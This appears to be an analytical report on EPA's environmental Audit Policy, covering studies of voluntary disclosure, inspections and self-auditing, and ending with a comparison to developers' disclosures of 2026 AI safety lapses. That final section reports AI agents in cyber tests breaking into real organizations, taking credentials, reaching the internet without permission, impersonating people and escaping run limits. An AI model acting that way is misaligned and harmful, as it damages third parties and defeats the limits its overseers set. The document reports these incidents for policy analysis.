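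Her model also estimated each facility's chance of an inspection in 2002. Facilities with a higher chance than their measured characteristics predicted also tended to have disclosed more in 2001 than those characteristics predicted, with a correlation of 0.45 between the two unexplained parts. One explanation is that managers who expected an inspection disclosed first, as the economic models predict. Another is that something missing from the data, such as a dangerous process or old equipment, attracted inspectors and also gave the facility more violations to disclose. Her analysis can't determine which explanation is right.

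### Stretesky's contrary result

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky, 2006) found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions lead companies to use the Audit Policy. The study compares all 551 companies that disclosed at least one violation between October 1, 1998 and September 30, 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that EPA caught violating an environmental law in the same two years and that had not used the policy.

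This is a case-control design. Medical researchers use it to study rare diseases, because a random sample of the population would contain too few patients. They start with patients, choose a comparison group without the disease, and look back for differences between the two. Disclosure is also rare enough to justify this design.

Stretesky concluded that agencies such as EPA can do relatively little to increase self-policing. Compared with the companies that EPA caught, the disclosers were also more likely to be large, and their violations were more likely to concern reporting than emissions or permits, which agrees with Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison of EPA's case files.

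### Why the studies disagree

Stretesky's comparison group may account for much of the disagreement. It consisted of 551 companies selected because regulators had detected a violation. Regulators are more likely to catch companies they inspect often, so such a group will contain many with long inspection records.

Suppose 10,000 companies are in violation. EPA inspects 2,000 of them often and catches 30% of these in a year. It rarely inspects the other 8,000 and catches 5%. Suppose also that frequent inspection triples the chance that a company discloses, from 2% to 6%.

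| | All violators | Caught by EPA | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often inspected | 2,000 | 600 | 120 |
| Rarely inspected | 8,000 | 400 | 160 |
| Share often inspected | 20% | 60% | 43% |

The disclosers have received more inspections than violators as a whole, but fewer than the companies that EPA caught. Comparing them with the caught companies could therefore wrongly suggest that inspections discourage disclosure. In this example, frequent inspection would have to multiply disclosures by six before those two groups looked the same, so finding no difference between them is compatible with a large effect of inspections.

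One advantage of Stretesky's comparison group is that every company in it had a violation it could have disclosed. Stafford compared disclosers with all hazardous waste facilities, including those with no violations to disclose, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. Suppose that inspections have no effect on disclosure and 2% of violators disclose regardless. If EPA concentrates its inspections on an industry where half the plants are in violation, 1% of the plants there will disclose. In an industry that EPA leaves alone because only a tenth of the plants are in violation, 0.2% will disclose. Inspections would then appear to make disclosure five times as likely.

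Researchers can reduce this error by accounting for a facility's size, type and past violations, as Stafford did, but they can't remove it because nobody knows how many undetected violations each facility has. Stafford cautions that her disclosure results are hard to interpret because her analysis does not model violations.

How a study measures enforcement also matters. Toffel and Short describe a 2005 study by Stretesky and Gabriel that also compared disclosers with companies caught by regulators, in this case for violations of the Clean Air Act. It found that companies in industries and regions with high inspection levels were more likely to disclose. A company's own inspection record is closely tied to whether regulators caught it. Inspection levels in its industry or region are less closely tied to that, and may better reflect the risk that managers think they face. The result suggests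 that the threat of inspection does affect disclosure, at least for air pollution.

Stretesky counted companies in the 2006 study, while Stafford, like Short and Toffel, counted facilities. The 1,158 or more facilities on EPA's list for 2001 came from only 431 separate disclosures. Suppose an inspector visits one plant, and the company responds by auditing and disclosing violations at 50 others. A study of facilities would record 50 disclosures by uninspected plants and miss the effect of the visit. Counting companies avoids this mistake, but a company with 50 plants is inspected somewhere in most years, so its inspection record is weak evidence of whether it felt unusual pressure.

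The Michigan notices suggest that many companies make these decisions for all their plants together. Evans and colleagues studied 171 firms that together owned 730 facilities. At 155 of the firms, either every facility gave notice of an audit over the six years or none did. That count includes firms that gave no notice anywhere, so it doesn't show that 155 headquarters ordered audits. But if headquarters often decides for many plants, the plants are not independent evidence, and a study that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of its results.

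Timing could also matter. Until EPA revised the policy in April 2000, a firm had only 10 days to report a violation, and all but the last months of the two years Stretesky studied came before then. A company that began an audit because of an inspection may often have missed that deadline. An inspection also rules out relief for violations at the site while it is under way, but may persuade the company to look harder for violations afterwards. A study that counts only inspections well before the disclosure will mostly pick up the second effect.

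The evidence as a whole favors Short and Toffel's view that firms disclose more when regulators are watching them. Stretesky's comparison is sound evidence of how disclosers differ from the companies that EPA catches, but not that enforcement has little effect on self-policing. Short and Toffel's study can support the claim that disclosure is more common among facilities under pressure from regulators, but it can't show how many disclosures EPA would gain by inspecting every facility more often, because EPA did not choose at random which facilities to pursue. Stafford's figures suggest that the gain would be very small for a typical small facility, which is close to Stretesky's practical advice even if his reasoning is doubtful.

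None of this shows that penalty relief itself increased self-policing. Every firm in these studies had the same federal offer, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without it.

### Why large firms disclose more

The studies agree that larger operations are more likely to disclose. Stretesky found this among companies, and the earlier version of Short and Toffel's paper found it among facilities. In Stafford's data, the facilities that produced the most hazardous waste were seven times more likely to disclose than a typical facility, but only a little over three times more likely to be inspected. A higher risk of inspection may therefore not fully explain why they disclose more.

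Large companies appear more often among disclosers partly because they have more plants. A company with 200 plants counts as a discloser if any one of them discloses, so large companies would be overrepresented even if each of their plants were no more likely to disclose than any other company's. Large facilities also have to follow more rules, which gives them more chances to break one.

Auditing is also cheaper per plant for a large firm. In the model that Evans and colleagues use, a firm can run audits for all its plants from one office instead of duplicating the work at each plant, but headquarters may misjudge how much auditing a particular plant needs. For a small firm, an audit can easily cost more than the penalty relief it might earn, and the firm may have no one who knows about the offer.

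The roughly 35,000 large generators in Stafford's data were 6% of all facilities but well over a third of those that disclosed. The other 94% hardly used the policy, which limits what EPA can expect from it in its current form.

### State immunity and privilege laws

The state laws offer different terms, so comparing them is the nearest thing to a test of whether more generous terms bring more disclosures. Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if state law gave them immunity for violations they reported themselves. An earlier version of their study reported only "some evidence" for an effect of immunity and none for an effect of audit privilege.

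Stafford's results are consistent with this. Immunity roughly doubled the chance that a typical facility would disclose, from about 2 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000, while privilege made no significant difference. The effect of immunity fits the economic models, which predict more disclosure when a firm owes less.

She also found a smaller increase, to about 3 in 10,000, in states with a self-policing policy. This may be the most relevant estimate for EPA, whose offer is also a policy and not a statute. But it measures the effect of adding a state policy to the federal one, and the federal policy's own effect may have been larger or smaller.

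The estimates for immunity and for state policies are weaker when Stafford looks only at large generators, and neither is statistically significant. The estimated effect of immunity falls only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.14 on her model's scale, but its margin of error doubles because the sample is much smaller. Immunity may well affect large generators about as much as it affects other facilities, but the sample has too few large generators to tell.

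Stafford's comparison between states also used disclosures from a single year, so it could not track a state before and after it passed a law. States that passed immunity laws may already have differed from the others. Some Colorado firms, for example, were disclosing violations before the state granted immunity. Reverse causation of this kind could make immunity laws look more effective than they were.

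Another weakness could make these estimates of immunity's effect on disclosure too low. A firm that discloses to its state regulator in return for immunity may never write to EPA, so a study based on EPA's list will miss it.

The laws also differ too much for a yes-or-no comparison. According to *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, a study of state industries over several years, the rewards ranged from modest cuts in penalties to complete immunity and secrecy for audit documents. Texas, Michigan and Utah amended their laws in 1997, and many states revised or clarified theirs to meet EPA's minimum requirements, so a state could count as having immunity in 2001 even though its firms had less protection than when the law passed.

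The effects of immunity and privilege are especially hard to separate because most states that adopted one adopted both. An estimate of the effect of privilege alone therefore depends heavily on how the five states with only privilege compare with the 24 that had no audit law. Anything else unusual about those five could hide a real effect or create a false one.

Privilege could be working even if studies reliably found that it does not increase disclosure. Stafford points out that it lowers the risks of auditing but gives a firm no direct reason to report what it finds. It could therefore lead to more audits and more unreported repairs, neither of which would appear on EPA's list of disclosures.

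## Studies of what happens after firms disclose or audit

A firm that gets penalty relief must promise EPA in writing to take steps to prevent another violation. If firms keep that promise, the policy may do more good by preventing later spills and violations than by getting missing reports filed. Some researchers have looked for this benefit by following facilities after they disclosed a violation. Others have compared facilities that audit with those that don't, whether or not they disclosed anything.

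Toffel and Short carried out the fullest study of disclosers. They followed a 2007 draft with a longer working paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, in 2008 and the final article in 2011. Toffel and Short had reason to expect little improvement. They cite a 2008 review of voluntary environmental programs, which concluded that participants did not improve more than firms that stayed out. In their view, joining is usually too easy to mean anything. EPA's WasteWise program, for instance, advertised itself as free, and any company, careful or careless, could join just by filling in a short online form.

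To disclose under the Audit Policy, a firm has to pay for an audit or a management system and admit to breaking the law, which may attract an inspector. Toffel and Short reasoned that a company with worse problems might not take that risk, so disclosures could help regulators tell well-run firms from badly run ones. This reasoning applies better to serious violations than to missing reports, because disclosing a missing report attracts less suspicion and often costs the firm nothing once EPA has waived the penalty.

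### Matching disclosers with similar facilities

Regulators had inspected many disclosing facilities unusually often before they disclosed, so comparing them with all other facilities would be misleading. Toffel and Short instead searched EPA's Clean Air Act records for similar facilities that had not disclosed. Each match had to be in the same industry as the discloser and have exactly the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure.

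The final sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed a violation. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed between 1997 and 2003, so the results apply to roughly a fifth of them. Toffel and Short had to leave out disclosing facilities that the Clean Air Act did not cover, that had no exact match, or that lacked data for the years before and after the disclosure.

They followed each facility from two years before the disclosure to five years after it and compared how much the two groups changed. If disclosers went from an average of 1.7 spills a year to 1.2, a drop of 0.5, and the matched facilities went from 1.5 to 1.35, a drop of 0.15, the method would credit disclosure with the difference of 0.35. The comparison removes any improvement the whole industry made, for example because of better equipment.

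Toffel and Short measured environmental performance by "one-time releases" of toxic chemicals, which come from events outside normal production, such as a ruptured tank, an earthquake or the cleanup of old pollution. Facilities above a certain size must report these releases to EPA every year. Audits could plausibly reduce them. A New Jersey regulator told Toffel and Short that storage tanks must have barriers around them large enough to hold the contents of a ruptured tank, and that maintaining the barriers can stop a leak from spreading.

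The 2007 draft looked at compliance records instead and found that they improved after disclosure. But those records also depend on inspectors, who find fewer violations if they visit less often, even if nothing at the plant has changed. Inspectors may also be more lenient with a firm that came forward, a possibility Toffel and Short raised in the draft. Data on one-time releases avoid both problems because facilities report the releases whether or not an inspector visits.

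A facility can leave a spill out of its reports, but that probably does not explain the result. Many disclosers had come forward because they had failed to file chemical reports. If they reported more carefully afterwards, their recorded releases should have gone up.

### What changed after disclosure

The table shows changes at disclosing facilities relative to their matches. A facility has a clean record if regulators did not cite it in the year of the disclosure or the two years before. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the 2008 paper.

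| Facilities | Change in one-time releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20% (−27% to −12%) | −17% (−24% to −9%) |
| Clean record | −23% (−33% to −12%) | −23% (−31% to −12%) |
| At least one citation | −7% (−20% to +8%) | −4% (−17% to +10%) |

Facilities in this part of the study averaged 1.7 one-time releases a year before disclosing, so the 20% fall amounts to 0.35 fewer a year. The odds that a disclosing facility had any such release in a given year fell by 43%. Toffel and Short counted releases but did not measure their size, so the paper doesn't show how much less pollution escaped.

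Almost all of the improvement was at facilities with clean records. Toffel and Short conclude that self-policing can help good facilities do better but "can't make a bad apple good". The second claim is too strong, because the interval for facilities with citations runs from a 20% fall to an 8% rise. They may have improved as much as the average discloser or not at all. The gap between the two groups is also only marginally significant for releases, though it is clearer for inspections. The probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is 6% for releases and 2% for inspections.

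Toffel and Short also can't say why facilities with citations might fail to improve. Some may have promised to police themselves without meaning it, while others may have meant it but lacked the skill. EPA would need to respond differently to each, with more inspections for the insincere firms and technical help for the others.

In the published version, Toffel and Short report that firms that disclosed violations improved their compliance and environmental performance, and they judge that these firms deserved the lighter enforcement they received.

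### Would these facilities have improved anyway?

Firms choose whether to disclose, so disclosers may be better managed than other firms. Large companies, which use the policy most, are also more likely to have environmental staff and regular training. Toffel and Short address part of this problem by comparing each facility with its own past, so that longstanding good management isn't counted as an effect of disclosure.

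Matching can't account for a change in management that happens at about the same time as the disclosure. Suppose a company replaces the manager of a neglected plant. The new manager orders an audit, discloses what it finds, trains the staff and replaces the worst valves. Releases fall after the disclosure, but they would have fallen just as much if the manager had done everything except disclose. Matching on industry and past inspections would not reveal this, because a new manager changes neither.

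A bad year before the audit could also make self-auditing look more effective than it is. If a plant audits itself because it has just had several spills, its releases will probably return to normal the next year with or without the audit. To check for this, Toffel and Short compared how the two groups' releases had changed over the two years before the disclosure and found no significant difference. That makes a temporary spike an unlikely explanation, but the check would not detect the effect of a new manager whose improvements began to show only after the disclosure.

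The study may also be biased in the other direction, because some of the matched facilities probably audited themselves and corrected what they found without telling EPA. If that reduced their spills, the study understates the effect of auditing.

EPA can use disclosure to decide where to send inspectors if it reliably indicates that a plant is well run, whether or not disclosing caused the improvement. To claim that penalty relief makes firms safer, EPA needs evidence that the disclosure, or the audit that the offer prompted, caused the improvement. The study is good evidence for the first use, at least for facilities with clean records, and weaker evidence that the policy caused the improvement.

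### Promises made under threat

Enforcement prompts disclosures, but a firm that discloses under pressure may not keep its promise to police itself. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) covers industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that committed to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed in response to an explicit threat of sanctions or if, as in the 2008 paper, they had poor compliance records.

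A plant that expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to comply, whereas a threat tied to a single request loses its force once the firm has answered it. EPA made threats of this second kind in letters urging industries to audit themselves or face a greater risk of inspection. These threats may have been weak. In the 2008 data, facilities that EPA had targeted with such a program received only about 5% more Clean Air Act inspections, though many of the programs may have concerned other laws.

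Short and Toffel's explanation is that an explicit threat undermines a firm's own sense that it ought to comply. A simpler explanation is that threats also get reluctant firms to disclose. Suppose 10 of 100 steel mills would disclose unprompted, and nine of them would keep their promise. After a threatening letter, 30 more mills disclose, and 15 of those keep theirs. The share of promises kept falls from 90% to 60%, even though the letter made no mill less sincere. The public is better off, because the number of mills that keep their promise rises from 9 to 24.

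A regulator should therefore be careful about treating low follow-through as a reason to stop sending such letters, but the finding is a reason to check on the firms that answer them.

### Studies that start from audits

Studies of firms that disclose violations leave out firms that audit and disclose nothing. Two 2011 studies examined auditing directly and had different results, which Evans and colleagues compare in their 2012 paper.

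Khanna and Widyawati studied facilities owned by S&P 500 companies that had answered a survey on how they managed environmental matters. They found that facilities complied better with the Clean Air Act if their parent company had an audit program. Evans, Liu and Stafford studied large and small businesses that produce hazardous waste, using the notices that Michigan facilities file before an audit. They found that audits had no significant effect on facilities' long-term compliance with hazardous waste law.

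Both studies adjusted for the fact that firms choose whether to audit. Without that adjustment, the estimated effect of audits could be biased in either direction. Some plants may audit because they are already careful, which makes audits look more useful than they are, while others may audit because they have a history of trouble, which makes audits look useless or even harmful.

The results don't necessarily conflict. Khanna and Widyawati studied compliance with air pollution rules in the same period as the audit program, while the Michigan study covered later compliance with hazardous waste rules. An audit could help for a year or two, until staff leave or equipment wears out. If so, firms would have to repeat their audits to keep the benefit, and a single audit prompted by an EPA offer would do little lasting good.

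The two studies also measured auditing differently. A company that reports an audit program may have plants that the auditors never visit, and it probably has other practices that improve compliance, such as company-wide training. The Michigan notices show more precisely which plants planned an audit, but a plant can audit without filing one. Suppose audits cut the share of plants with violations from 10% to 8%, and half of the plants without a notice also audit. The plants without a notice would then average 9%, so comparing them with plants that filed one would show only half of the true effect. Evans and colleagues think few Michigan plants audited without filing a notice, because doing so gave up their claim to immunity.

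In their 2012 paper, they used the notices again, this time for facilities under the Clean Air Act, and estimated the effect of audits on compliance in two ways. One estimate treated each facility as making its own decisions, and the other allowed for signs that the parent company decided for several plants at once. The two estimates differed. If headquarters orders audits at every plant, it probably sets other rules for every plant too, and a study that looks at one plant at a time may attribute the effect of those rules to the audits.

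Surveys of companies by GAO in 1995 and EPA in 1999 were more positive, both suggesting that audits improved environmental performance. But firms that pay for audits are likely to think well of them, so the Michigan result deserves more weight, even though it comes from a single state. Audits may improve compliance in the short run, but nobody has so far shown a lasting effect.

### Fewer inspections as a reward

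Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected disclosers less often afterwards, and Stafford had earlier found the same in her data on hazardous waste facilities. EPA never promised fewer inspections, and in its 1986 statement it refused to do so. In 1997 it said that it might treat a facility that audits as a lower priority for inspection, but that the decision would remain at its discretion.

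Inspectors disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others. A former EPA attorney said the agency tended to see disclosures as a "red flag". The records show that, on average, regulators took the more trusting view.

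In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators also relaxed their scrutiny of firms that joined another EPA program, 33/50, a voluntary effort to reduce pollution.

The two studies of the Audit Policy differ on which facilities benefited more. In Toffel and Short's data, inspections fell for facilities with clean records and did not change measurably for the rest. Stafford found that facilities with poor records benefited more than those with good ones.

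Her result follows from her model of enforcement, which builds on a 1988 model by the economist Winston Harrington. Regulators put facilities into a good group, which they inspect rarely, and a target group, which they inspect often. A facility caught in a violation goes into the target group, and a disclosure gives it a chance of moving to the good group. Suppose inspectors visit 10% of the good group and 40% of the target group each year, and a disclosure gives a target facility an even chance of moving. Its risk of inspection then falls from 40% to 25% on average. A facility already in the good group can't lower its risk of inspection by disclosing.

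Toffel and Short propose instead that regulators interpret a disclosure based on what they already think of the firm, taking it as a sign of honesty from a facility they trust and as further evidence of trouble from one they distrust.

The studies may disagree partly because Toffel and Short measure proportional changes, while Stafford measures changes in the probability of an inspection. If the risk falls from 10% to 8% at a facility with a good compliance record, that is a drop of a fifth, or two percentage points. If it falls from 40% to 36% at a facility with a poor record, that is a drop of only a tenth, but four points. Both studies could then be right by their own measures. Toffel and Short's confidence interval for facilities with citations includes a drop of a tenth, though their best estimate is close to zero.

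The studies also cover different laws and periods. Toffel and Short followed facilities for up to five years and matched them on past inspections, while Stafford used disclosures from a single year and inspections from the next. Disclosers in her data were more likely to be inspected for reasons she could not measure, so her estimate of the reward depends on how well her model separates those reasons from the effect of disclosing. Toffel and Short's result is more reliable for air pollution, but it may not hold for hazardous waste.

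The reward for disclosing was small. Facilities in Toffel and Short's sample averaged 0.64 inspections a year, so a 17% cut spared a discloser about one inspection every nine years. Time since the last inspection mattered far more. A facility that had gone four years or longer without one could expect 86% more inspections than a facility inspected the year before. At the sample's average rate, the cut freed about 75 inspections a year across the 688 disclosers, out of nearly 12,800 for the whole sample. EPA hoped that self-policing would let it concentrate on other firms, but savings of less than 1% would have helped little.

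For most facilities, the cut in inspections was also worth too little to motivate disclosure. If a third of inspections find a violation, as in Stafford's data, and the penalty is $17,800, the average for EPA's administrative cases in the 1990s, then 0.11 fewer inspections a year saves a facility about $650 a year.

But if any inspection of a facility would uncover a $1 million violation, the same cut saves the facility about $110,000 a year on average. The facility can try to get that cut by disclosing a missing report, for which EPA charges little or nothing. Stafford concludes that facilities may be able to use disclosures strategically in this way, and the tactic costs little because most disclosed violations are minor.

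The evidence that firms used disclosure as a diversion on a large scale is weak. Releases fell at facilities that disclosed, and regulators gave the largest cuts to the facilities whose releases fell most. Neither should have happened if most disclosures had been diversions. Both findings are averages, though, so a few firms with serious violations could be hidden among hundreds of honest ones. A plant that has run for years without a required filter would also not show up in data on one-time releases, because its extra pollution is part of normal production.

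A clean record offers only limited protection against such firms. At the average inspection rate, a facility can earn a clean record by passing about two inspections in three years, and nine out of ten hazardous waste facilities in Stafford's data had not been inspected in five years. Toffel and Short suggest that regulators could screen firms before admitting them to voluntary programs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration already does this. It exempts companies from routine inspections only if they have a comprehensive safety program and low injury rates, so disclosing violations is not enough to qualify.

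The case for rewarding disclosers with fewer inspections is therefore reasonable for facilities that inspectors already know well but weak for the rest. Even for the well-known facilities, regulators would be unwise to cut inspections much further than they did. Short and Toffel's 2010 results suggest that firms keep their promises when they expect regulators to watch them, so a large cut could remove firms' reason for the behavior it was meant to reward.

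EPA's present system may not produce the same pattern. All of these studies cover disclosures from before 2004, long before eDisclosure made it possible for a disclosure to go unread. If inspectors never see a disclosure, it can't lead them to reward the firm or become suspicious of it.

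## What AI developers disclosed about their own safety lapses in 2026

In 2026 four of the largest AI developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during testing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited any promise of lighter penalties in its report, so the cases give some idea of what firms disclose without an offer like EPA's.

A safety lapse is an event or practice at an AI developer that breaks a law, a published safety commitment or the limits set for a system. Most of the 2026 lapses happened during tests of how well a model can hack, which developers run to decide what safeguards it needs. The model was supposed to attack a practice target but reached real organizations. Whether the intrusions broke any law is unsettled, so the comparison with EPA's conditions treats each one as if it were a violation.

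### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The victim, Hugging Face, made the first disclosure. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own monitoring had caught the intrusion earlier that week. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

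OpenAI came forward five days later, on July 21, when it notified Hugging Face and published a preliminary account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's first security alert to July 19 and its discovery of the link to Hugging Face to July 20.

It is less clear who discovered the lapse. In its July account, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with finding the activity. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence from an OpenAI conference talk. He wrote that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI claims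 to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's alert may have shown that something was wrong on its own network, and Hugging Face may then have told it that the same agents had attacked another company.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) communicating and accessing the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the May activity was. OpenAI disclosed it on August 26 in a technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes as a series of missed signals.

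EPA would treat these as two lapses. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach two days after its alert, well within the 21 days the Audit Policy allows. For the unauthorized internet access, the 21 days started when staff first saw it and ran out in mid-June, but OpenAI took about three months to disclose it.

OpenAI added to its disclosure several times. On July 28 it reported that its models had also used four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on August 26. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period excludes the warnings in May and the alert on July 19, so the outside review did not cover who at OpenAI knew about the problem and when, which matters most for disclosure.

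### Anthropic's review and the testing company

On July 23, prompted by a lapse OpenAI had announced two days earlier, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Staff found suspicious runs that day and stopped all cybersecurity testing. By the next day they had identified intrusions at three organizations, the earliest from April. Anthropic sent notices on July 27 and published its findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

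The two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic included unflattering details, such as that one model continued after recognizing that its target was real. It also acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have read their records more thoroughly, and said it was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts.

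All three intrusions happened in tests run with Irregular, an outside company that also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic had notified Irregular on July 27 and writes that neither company knew of the problem before Anthropic's review, so that review probably also led to the notices to the other developers.

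Those developers responded differently. By August 5, OpenAI had published an account of an Irregular test in which its model attacked a real website (Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*). Meta confirmed a breach that day, but only after a news report (Fortune, 2026). The report, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

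In its statement, Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular and said it was investigating (The Star, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). An NPR reporter called the statement "very brief and vague" (Huo, 2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*).

In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Google first acknowledged this publicly on September 18, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. Google said the model had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google had notified the authorities, made sure the three companies knew, and worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Google said it had not announced the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according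 to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

A firm that did not disclose a violation for that reason would get no relief under the Audit Policy, which covers even harmless violations only if the firm discloses them. Google did more than the firms in the economic models that fix violations without reporting them, because it told the victims. But other companies that tested AI models in the same way could not learn from its case.

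The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had its own lapse between July 25 and 28. In 19 of 122 test attempts, agents acted on the live internet without approval, in some cases against real people and organizations. The institute believed they had done no harm. It published the figures by August 5, about a week after the activity ended, in a technical report that Willison quotes.

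### Lapses that surfaced later

Anthropic's July report listed three incidents, and in September the company acknowledged a fourth (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). ETV Bharat notes that a researcher who cited safety concerns had resigned before the September disclosure, though this doesn't prove that the resignation prompted it. In October Anthropic described further activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. Two sources told The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

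Outsiders found several of OpenAI's lapses. In September independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Three of them then reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and announced in October that OpenAI's agents had edited pages and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool.

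Carlson (2026) mentions in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* that OpenAI's agents also got into the statistics reporting service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to reports, the agents gained access on June 18, and OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on September 10. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run immediately if a model goes online without permission.

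In October, agents run by Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI published a report on the incident, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, and found that the agents had not accessed any private data.

### The cases against EPA's conditions

EPA requires a written report to the agency, but in this table a public statement or a notice to a government counts as disclosure. "Unclear" means the answer can't be determined from the public accounts.

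| Case | Systematic discovery | Independent of others | Within 21 days | Correction within 60 days | Free of serious harm | Likely relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organizations | Probably | Yes | Yes, 7 days | Unclear | Yes | Full, if it corrected in time |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Unclear | No | Yes, 2 days | Unclear | Probably | None |
| OpenAI, Medicare | Probably | Unclear | Only if found on or after August 20 | Unclear | Unclear | Too little known |
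| OpenAI, RubyGems | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| Meta | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Probably none |
| Google | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Yes, by Google's account | At most 75%, depending on when it told the authorities |

Anthropic has the strongest claim to penalty relief. Its one weak point on discovery is that EPA defines a self-audit as a periodic review, and this was a single search prompted by another company's accident. If EPA counted that against Anthropic, relief would drop to 75%. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic met the correction requirement. It stopped the tests at once, but its July report mostly describes changes it still planned to make, and EPA's 60-day correction deadline would have fallen on September 21.

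OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack quickly, but its disclosure would not meet EPA's independence condition because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and gone to law enforcement. EPA makes an exception for firms unaware of an investigation, but only for civil investigations. The RubyGems case also fails the condition because the researchers published first.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI corrected the problems behind the July breach in time. The policy's 60 days for correction, counted from OpenAI's alert, would have ended on September 17. California alleges that on September 20 another OpenAI agent escaped its limits during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). According to the state, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. If EPA had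 already granted relief for the July breach, its rule on repeat violations would probably have barred relief for the September incident.

Under EPA's rule on contractors, Meta and Google would have had 21 days to disclose from when Irregular had reason to suspect a problem. That was July 27 at the latest, so the deadline would have been no later than August 17. Meta's statement came in time, but the press had already exposed the breach. A news story isn't on EPA's list of disqualifying events, but a regulator's imminent discovery of the violation is, and a regulator who reads the story is about to discover it. Google's public confirmation came a month too late. Google could qualify only if it told the authorities by mid-August, and The Business Times gives no date for that notice. Neither company found the lapse through its own audit, so full relief is unlikely.

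The harm in these cases was mild by EPA's standard. The known damage was to data and computer systems, and EPA has seldom refused relief because of the harm a violation caused. But a regulator could argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company without human control may have endangered the public, which would also rule out relief. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California makes a similar argument, calling OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance that puts public safety at risk.

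### Why the developers came forward

The best-documented motive is OpenAI's announcement, which Anthropic names as the reason for its review, commending OpenAI for publishing. Fear that its victims would expose the incidents can't have mattered much at first, since the two it reached had noticed nothing, in one case possibly for three months. But OpenAI's news made it likely that reporters, customers and other testers would start asking every developer about similar incidents. Once Anthropic had notified Irregular and the victims, several outside organizations also knew, and it could no longer count on secrecy.

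Reputation probably mattered as well. Anthropic's report ends by listing four ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, the first being that Anthropic had found them itself. Anthropic could make that claim only by publishing before a reporter did.

Press reporting best explains when Meta and Google disclosed their breaches. Irregular told both companies about the same fault in late July. Meta confirmed its breach in early August and Google in mid-September, each after a newspaper or website had the story. Both might have published later anyway, but Google had decided that its case did not need an announcement. OpenAI also had an Irregular case, and Willison mentions no press report before it published its account. By then OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny over Hugging Face, and the UK institute was about to publish, or had just published, a report involving its models.

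Official pressure mostly came after the first disclosures. In an August 7 letter to Meta, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester called for federal disclosure obligations for tests of advanced models (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Fifteen states joined in demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California served the company with an investigative subpoena in October.

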